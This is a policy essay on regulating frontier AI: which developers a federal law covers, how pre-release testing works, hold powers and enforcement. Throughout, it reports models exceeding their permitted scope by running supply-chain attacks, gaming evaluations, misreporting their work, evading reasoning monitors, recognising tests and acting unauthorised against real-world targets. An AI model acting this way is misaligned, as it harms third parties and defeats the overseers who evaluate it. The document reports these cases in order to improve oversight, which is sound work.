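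Whether a change to a model requires a new review should depend on what the change does. Anthropic's framework would require a new system card when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or when the developer releases it with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. A law should also cover changes that give a model new tools for acting on outside systems. A developer could avoid a full review of every weekly update by running a short standard set of tests each time and repeating the longer ones only if the scores rose by an agreed amount.

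The distinction between an old model and a new one may eventually disappear, because developers are working on models that learn continuously. Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "the model" may then no longer be a single fixed thing. A covered company should therefore also reassess its models at regular intervals, even if it has not announced an update.

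### Open weights

Open-weight models need the strictest check before release because the developer cannot withdraw them. The developer also has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so it should test a version it has deliberately trained to be harmful, as OpenAI did in 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models.

This puts the duty on the original developer, which has the money and expertise, and exempts most fine-tuners. A law that covered everyone who fine-tunes an open model would reach thousands of students and small businesses, more than officials could review, and would still miss a criminal working at home.

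Supporters reasonably point out that open models let independent researchers study AI and let small companies build products without depending on a few large suppliers. Strict rules in the United States could also lead customers to choose Chinese open models. Both points support a high threshold, but neither justifies exempting the most capable open models altogether, as the framework under Trump's June order does. A developer whose tests raise concerns could first offer the model through an interface it controls and publish the weights some months later, once defenders have had time to use it.

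### Foreign models

If a foreign company sells access to its model in the United States, Congress can hold the company to the same duties as an American developer. The European Union already regulates American developers this way.

A foreign company that publishes weights from abroad is much harder to regulate. Blocking downloads would achieve little because copies would soon appear elsewhere, and a ban would probably face a free-speech challenge. The United States could make access to advanced chips conditional on testing, but this would work less well on a developer that can get chips from another country.

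Congress does have power over the American cloud companies that host such models and sell access to them. It could require a host to wait for a safety assessment before offering a very capable foreign model. The federal testing centre, which already tests some Chinese models after their release, could do the assessment once for all hosts. This would cover most commercial use, but it would not stop a hacker who had downloaded the weights.

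### A workable scope clause

No single number covers all these cases, so a federal law would need several tests, and meeting any one of them should be enough. A workable clause could contain the following:

- **Spending.** The law covers a company that, together with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the past year or plans to this year.
- **Compute.** It also covers anyone who plans a training run above 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning and the generation of training data by other models.
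- **Designation.** The testing centre can add a developer below both thresholds if its model matches those of covered developers in a listed dangerous ability. The centre must give reasons, and the developer can appeal to a court.
- **Models.** A covered developer's duties extend to any model, including one it uses only internally, that is materially more capable or has weaker safeguards than those it has already assessed.
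- **Moments.** Duties apply at the start of large training runs, before risky internal use, before any outside access and after major updates.
- **Hosts.** An American company cannot sell access to a designated foreign model until the centre has assessed it.
- **Revision.** The Commerce Department reviews the numbers every year and can change them by rule.

Congress has to grant the power to revise the numbers explicitly. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses how American courts have become less willing to defer to agencies, so a company could challenge a new threshold if Congress had not clearly allowed it. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that the testing centre maintain a definition based on capabilities. That is a good long-term aim, but with its current budget the centre could not test every model that might qualify, and it can use the spending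 and compute tests to decide which models to test first.

This clause would cover a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing, which would not count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act's test. It would also cover GPT-5 regardless of how much compute OpenAI used, because OpenAI spends enough to qualify. A small company with a model like Kimi K2 would be outside the law unless the centre designated it, and the centre might not learn about the model until its weights were public. The law would also not cover someone who fine-tunes an open model at home, and only ordinary criminal law would apply to what that person did with the result.

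## What pre-release tests must contain and what they can show

A law that only told covered developers to "test" their models would achieve little, because a company could comply by asking its model a few questions. In a useful test programme, the developer first decides which harms matter and works out how a model could contribute to them. It then measures the model's abilities, attacks its safeguards, observes how it behaves, and compares the results with limits set beforehand.

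### Choosing the harms

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for deciding which dangerous abilities to track. The risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three groups of abilities met these criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe" harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law on catastrophic risk sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI says its other safeguards cover many smaller harms.

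The word "measurable" is more worrying. OpenAI put sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test) in a separate research category, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. It makes sense not to set limits on something nobody can measure well, but immature tests don't make a harm less likely. This is a good reason for Congress to name the harms itself.

The developer then needs a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, what steps they would take and which steps they would find difficult. Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a hospital's computers. The gang can already write a convincing fake email, so a model that writes a better one adds little. A model that finds an unknown flaw in the hospital's software removes a much harder step, so testers should spend their time testing for that ability.

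OpenAI required safeguards for its Astra model against severe cyber harm, both from malicious users and from the model taking unauthorised action. Filtering customers' requests does little to prevent the latter, because there may be no malicious request to block.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers remove its refusals, give it suitable software tools, let it work for a long time and allow several attempts. They may also train it further on the kind of task in the test. Without this effort, a low score may only show that the tester did too little to draw out the model's ability. UK AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

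A test's time limit can change its result. In the Zero Energy hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated company in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester who stopped every run after five hours would have recorded no successes.

The same test was too easy in other ways. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). These conditions make the result weaker evidence about a real company's network.

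Tests of single skills can mislead too. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks on average, but completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in only 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An attacker has to get every necessary step right, so testers need to measure whole attacks as well as individual skills.

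### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often exploited flaws in the test or used methods the task did not allow. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

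METR usually counts each cheating attempt as a failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

There is a case for each way of scoring cheating. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding a way around the rules is also a skill, and for some dangers it is the one that matters. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but this outside assessment relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI, the developer, had supplied.

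This is much worse than ordinary uncertainty. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Every value in that wide range led to roughly the same judgment about risk.

Cheating is common, though usually less disruptive. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least some of the time, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers need to read the records of what a model did, because a score alone doesn't show how the model got it.

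### What a number of runs can support

Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 of its test runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, by the "rule of three". If customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

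The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Repeating one prompt 300 times mostly shows how the model responds to that prompt.

A small test sample can easily miss rare but serious misbehaviour. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A tester who tried only 300 of those tasks, chosen at random, would have had about an 83% chance of seeing no flags.

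Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and Tech Jack Solutions relays a later result of 6 of 10 for a newer version. The 95% intervals are about 7–65% and 26–88%, so these results don't show that the newer version is better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

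About ten runs can be enough when the result is extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, so its true success rate is probably above 74%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so these runs are enough to show that Astra is better at this test.

### The biology trial

Hacking tests can run entirely on computers, but a test of biological risk eventually has to involve people in a laboratory. The research group Active Site ran such a trial between June and August 2025, published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet, and both groups attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus.

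About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This result is reassuring. It is also a useful correction to written tests, on which models had been doing very well, because being able to answer a question about a procedure is different from being able to carry it out.

However, those percentages represent only about nine successful participants in total, too few to rule out that AI help more than doubled the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by statistically significant margins. The trial supports the conclusion that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It does not show that the help was worthless, and its results do not cover people with some training, who may be the greater danger. No one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models,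 so a developer citing the trial to support a new release would be relying on evidence about much weaker models.

### Attacking the safeguards

If a model has a dangerous ability, testers should then find out how hard it is for a customer to use it. They should attack the version that customers will get, including its filters and account checks. An expert team will nearly always get through eventually, so the most useful result is how much skill, time and money it took. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for finding jailbreaks that work against even the best-defended systems.

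Test results also depend on how long testers persist. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the federal testing centre's staff first thought the flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, and only later worked out how to exploit them. If they had stopped testing before then, their report would have been much too favourable.

When a model's weights are open, testers have to attack the safeguards inside the model, because users can remove any others. One such safeguard is removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI tried this on open protein models and found that it worked but might not last if someone trained the model further, a weakness that tests without further training would have missed.

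### How the model behaves

A model can also cause harm that no customer asked for. Evaluators test for this by giving the model a task, tools and an opportunity to exceed its instructions, then observing what it does.

AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before its release, using a simulated security test in which the model could attack software outside the permitted scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the permitted scope explicit, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

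A reader needs the number of runs to judge whether chance could explain the difference between the models. The percentages would fit 14 attacks in 48 runs for one model and 3 in 48 for the other, and if those were the counts, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The design of the test probably affected the result. AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, but many customers leave agents to work unattended, so the situation is plausible.

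By contrast, in OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra got 34 serious flags and Sol got 73, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned. Both results can be correct, because a model can behave better in ordinary office work and worse during a hacking exercise. A single "alignment score" would not show this difference. A developer allowed to choose one test could choose the one its model passes.

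Tests like these can affect a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to press ahead without permission. But OpenAI's tests have also missed such problems. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared only when staff began using a model designed for long tasks. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

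### Models that recognise a test

These tests rely on a model behaving as it would elsewhere. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and AISI considers Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its result.

Test awareness can distort results in either direction. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger. It may also conclude that the scenario is fake and do things it would not do to a real company, so the test overstates the danger. Evaluators can make the simulation more realistic, but this is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sealed environment designed to reveal little, and the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

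Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, but this works only if the reasoning is accurate and complete. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning, mostly when testers had instructed them to try. Without such instructions, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, so the finding is more a reason for caution about the method than evidence that Astra hides its plans.

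METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot show whether a clean result means a safer model or a better-hidden problem, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

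### Setting the pass line first

Before it sees any test results, a developer should decide which results would stop a release. Otherwise, staff with a launch date will find it easy to argue that a bad result came from an unrealistic test. OpenAI's framework partly follows this approach. A model that reaches the framework's "High" capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But the company itself decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as the framework requires.

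The scoring rules also need to be set in advance. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would have been below the threshold or far above it, depending on how METR treated cheating.

Uncertainty about the true failure rate should count against the developer. Suppose the limit is a 1% rate of serious unauthorised actions. A developer with no failures in 100 runs has not met it, because the true rate could be 3%. It would need about 300 runs with no failures, or about 475 with one. It would also have to commit to the number of runs beforehand, since a company that keeps adding runs until it passes is more likely to pass by luck. A rule based only on the observed rate would reward small samples instead of careful testing.

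Developers have begun to discuss common limits. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it measures general ability, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their skill at hacking or their tendency to deceive.

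A test result also stops being reliable when the model changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI revises its European model reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. A developer retesting a model should repeat the old tests under the same conditions, or it won't know whether a different score comes from the model or the test.

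### What fits into 30 days

The June order and Gottheimer's bill both give reviewers about 30 days. Whether that is enough depends on whether the tests already exist.

| Work | Documented time | Does it fit into 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| One run of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra | About 15 hours (median) | Yes |
| A series of 122 evaluation attempts at AISI | 4 days, July 25–28, 2026 | Yes |
| The biology trial with novices | About two months, plus preparation and analysis | No |
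| Apollo Research's study of whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against it | 4 months, with a team of six | No |
| Building Zero Energy | 5 months | No |

Computer tests can run in parallel. At the median time and cost, 300 runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra would take 193 days in sequence and cost about $50,000. With 30 copies of the network, they would take about a week. That cost is trivial for a frontier developer, so there is little excuse for reporting only ten runs when a decision depends on a precise rate. Reading the records takes longer, though software can help with some of it. Speed also has limits, as AISI showed in the evaluation that included the 122 attempts Willison describes, where it had given agents internet access and the agents acted against real targets.

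The time spent on testing before release has varied widely. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's newer models had only days to do so. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

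Thirty days is therefore enough to run established tests properly on a nearly finished model and to attack its safeguards for a few weeks. It is too short to invent a test for a new danger, run a trial with people, or study how training shaped a model's behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that none occurred during internal use, and that monitors would detect it. Evaluators could not check the claim about internal use in a month by prompting the finished model.

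The slow work has to start before the last 30 days. Developers could give evaluators versions of a model during training, then use those 30 days to repeat the main tests on the final version. They would also need to check for anything that had changed. If reviewers then found something serious and unexplained, they would need more time, and a fixed deadline would pressure them to guess.

### Safety cases

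Test results alone don't explain why a model is safe enough to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) re-examines the idea from the standpoint of those industries.

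A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model through our app will not substantially increase the risk of a major cyberattack". The developer divides it into smaller claims that it can support with evidence. The simplest argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, even when testers try hard to make it. After Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly use that argument for Astra. It would instead have to show that its safeguards keep attackers from using the ability, that its monitoring catches those who get through, and that the model will not attack anyone on its own. Each of these claims needs different tests, and writing the claims down shows which ones have weak support.

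On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI systems harder to analyse than aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to release.

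The main objection is that safety cases reward persuasive writing. The developer chooses the structure, selects the evidence and wants to conclude that the model is safe. In aviation, for example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the plane was already safe and treated the work as paperwork. AI developers may be more prone to this mistake than aircraft engineers, who understand most of how their machines work.

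According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require someone who did not write the safety case to look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. The dissenting report is a good idea because it makes finding flaws somebody's job, but the dissenter, the people who wrote the safety case and the leaders with a veto all work for the same company.

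Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but worries about their reliance on listing risks, since a developer can address every risk on a list and still miss the one that matters. Any safety case has this limit, but the alternative is usually an informal argument that has the same gaps and that outsiders cannot examine. Safety cases are worth requiring if reviewers also get the underlying records and the dissenting report, and if a well-written argument cannot make up for a failed test.

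### What belongs in the statute

Congress should write into law the parts of testing that involve a choice about how much risk the public should bear, or that a company has an incentive to avoid. Technical details should go in standards that the federal testing centre updates.

| Part of the programme | Fix in the statute | Leave to updated standards |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | A minimum list: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | More detailed threat models, and new harms as they emerge |
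| Capability | Serious elicitation on a version with reduced safeguards | Tasks, tools, time limits and computing budgets |
| Safeguards | Attacks on the version customers will get | Methods of attack and how much effort testers must make |
| Conduct | Tests for deception and unauthorised action, with checks for test awareness | Scenarios and ways of detecting awareness |
| Pass line | Limits and scoring rules filed before testing, with uncertainty counted against the developer | The numbers |
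| Reporting | Number of runs, intervals, all failed tests, known flaws, and the safety case with its dissent | Format and statistical methods |
| Time | A minimum period of access, and more time for an unexplained serious result | The length needed for each kind of test |

Specific tests don't belong in a statute because they can become outdated quickly. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to beat Zero Energy, a hacking test, but models did so before the year ended. If Congress had made that test the legal standard for dangerous hacking ability, it would have to pass another act to replace it. Keeping some tasks secret also makes tests more reliable, because developers can train a model on published ones, deliberately or by accident.

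Leaving everything to standards would also be a mistake, because a standards body that depends on the industry's cooperation could gradually weaken the requirements, and a company could argue in court that the statute never required it to test a model's conduct at all. OpenAI wants common international standards for evaluation, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that under OpenAI's proposal these would not automatically create mandatory reviews before release. Such standards would make test results easier to compare, but a developer could still decline to produce any.

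## The power to stop a release, and enforcement

A pre-release test changes little unless the law attaches a consequence to failing it. The most direct consequence is a ban on releasing the model until the developer fixes the problem, which someone must have the authority to impose. Fines and lawsuits work less directly, by making an unsafe release expensive.

### Four ways to design hold power

| Design | Who has to prove what | If the agency is late | The error it risks |
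|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The model waits | Keeping useful models off the market |
| Review with a deadline | The agency must find a problem in time | The developer can release the model | Letting dangerous models through when reviewers are overworked |
| Self-certification with recall | The developer vouches for the model, and the agency must prove a defect | Sales continue | Acting only after someone is hurt |
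| Court order | The agency must convince a judge that serious harm is imminent | The developer can release the model | Missing dangers that are serious but uncertain |

American drug law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug before it is sold. The company must provide evidence that the drug is safe and, since 1962, "substantial evidence" that it works. If the FDA misses its target date, the drug stays off the market. Officials have a reason to be slow, because the public hears about patients harmed by an approved drug but rarely about patients who died waiting for one.

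More money reduced the delays. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But the approval process can miss a danger. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks.

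Aircraft makers need approval too, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of the makers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This delegation failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and later made it more powerful without telling the officials who set pilot training. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known about some of the problems but had not told the agency.

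The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. In December 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash. AI evaluators should report directly to the government instead of through the developer, but officials also need to be willing to act on what they learn.

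Car makers don't need approval before they sell a car. Since 1966 they have certified their own cars against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a defect after the cars go on sale. This system is quick, but it relies on someone noticing the defect. For about a decade, some General Motors engineers knew about an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. The agency considered investigating in 2007 and decided not to. The company began its recall in 2014, and a compensation fund later linked 124 deaths to the switch.

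Recall works better for AI models that run on the developer's own servers than for cars, because the developer can withdraw them within hours. It does not work for open weights, so a developer should need approval before publishing them, even if Congress chooses a lighter system for everyone else.

A review with a deadline protects developers from officials who never decide. But it also gives developers a reason to hand over incomplete documents and wait for time to run out. Merger law largely solves this problem. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, another 30-day wait normally begins once the companies have supplied it. Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the NSA misses the deadline, and Congress could add a rule like the one in merger law.

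Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would bear the whole burden of proof when it seeks a court order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. For any court order, the developer holds most of the evidence, so the government needs a right to see it before it can prove its case.

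Senators discussed reducing this problem by letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The developer would have to produce evidence, even if the government still had to justify blocking the model. But the talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

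### How much proof a hold should need

The amount of proof should depend partly on how long the hold lasts. As a rough guide, a hold is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of a disaster × damage from the disaster > cost of the delay

Suppose a 30-day hold would cost a developer and its customers $500 million, and the attack officials fear would cause $20 billion in damage. The hold is worthwhile if it makes the attack at least 2.5 percentage points less likely. At the same monthly rate, a year-long ban would cost about $6 billion, so it would have to make the attack 30 points less likely.

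Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, and a month's hold reduces the risk only if someone uses the month to fix the model or prepare for its release. Even so, a short hold should require less proof than a long ban. Requiring "imminent" harm is defensible for a ban but too strict when officials only want to give testers three more weeks to explain a strange result. Congress could allow one short hold on credible written evidence and require officials to persuade a judge before extending it.

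### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later Anthropic suspended both because of a government order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

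The order barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

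The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, who said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

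In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, suspending Fable did little to stop attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government did not publish a technical reply.

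Anthropic then trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The suspension led to a safety fix in 18 days, though the problem may have been minor. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and the government had no deadline for deciding whether the fix was good enough.

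### What federal law already allows

Export controls are a weak legal basis for stopping a release. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners in general. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether letting someone use a model "releases" its technology, since the user never sees the weights or source code. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

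A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, but the controls ended a week later, so the court may never decide whether the order was legal. Even if it was, it could restrict only foreigners' access, because it relied on export law. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept selling the model to all Americans, including criminals.

The FTC can act against deceptive claims, such as advertising a safeguard that the company has switched off. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This second power could cover a dangerous product even if the company never promised it was safe, but it is untested against a risk like biological weapons, where the likely injury is hard to prove in advance.

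On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). It also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). The FTC has not said whether it has found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

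On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify. It made a similar demand of OpenAI in 2023, asking for its advertisements and public statements about its products' capabilities and risks, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

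The FTC is therefore well placed to find out whether companies' safety claims matched what their staff knew, but its power to punish is weaker. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act, so it gets an order against the company and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Those penalties can be large. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking a 2012 privacy order. But this process is badly suited to a disaster that might happen only once, because the FTC usually can't seek penalties until a company has committed a second violation.

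The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports from developers, also lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. It is a weak basis for blocking a release. Wilfully refusing to provide information carries a fine of up to $10,000, a small sum for a frontier developer, or up to a year in prison.

The federal government can use its purchasing to make companies test their models without creating a new regulator. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a framework for assessing the AI models it develops or buys. WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the framework is due by June 2027 and must include testing procedures and security requirements. A company can avoid both by not selling to the Pentagon.

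### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Officials can't use these powers on a problem they don't know about. In October 2026 the State Department learned from Anthropic that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that another had sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, and that the company took more than two months to tell them. In response, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report and fix such incidents immediately.

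The Force called incident reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement did not specify how officials would check compliance or punish a company that did not report. Congress could create a real duty by requiring companies to report near misses as well as injuries within a set time after anyone at the company discovers them.

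In aviation, the FAA encourages such reports by generally waiving the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA. A similar rule for AI could reduce or waive the penalty for a promptly reported accident and impose a heavy one for hiding it. It should not protect a company that keeps having the same accident, because the company could then avoid penalties by reporting each accident without fixing the problem.

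Employees often know about a problem long before it appears in a company's reports. Federal law protects whistleblowers industry by industry, and Congress has not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI developers. A statute should protect people who tell the government about what they reasonably believe is a serious danger, even if they turn out to be wrong. It should also override confidentiality agreements and cover contractors and outside evaluators, who may see as much as the staff do.

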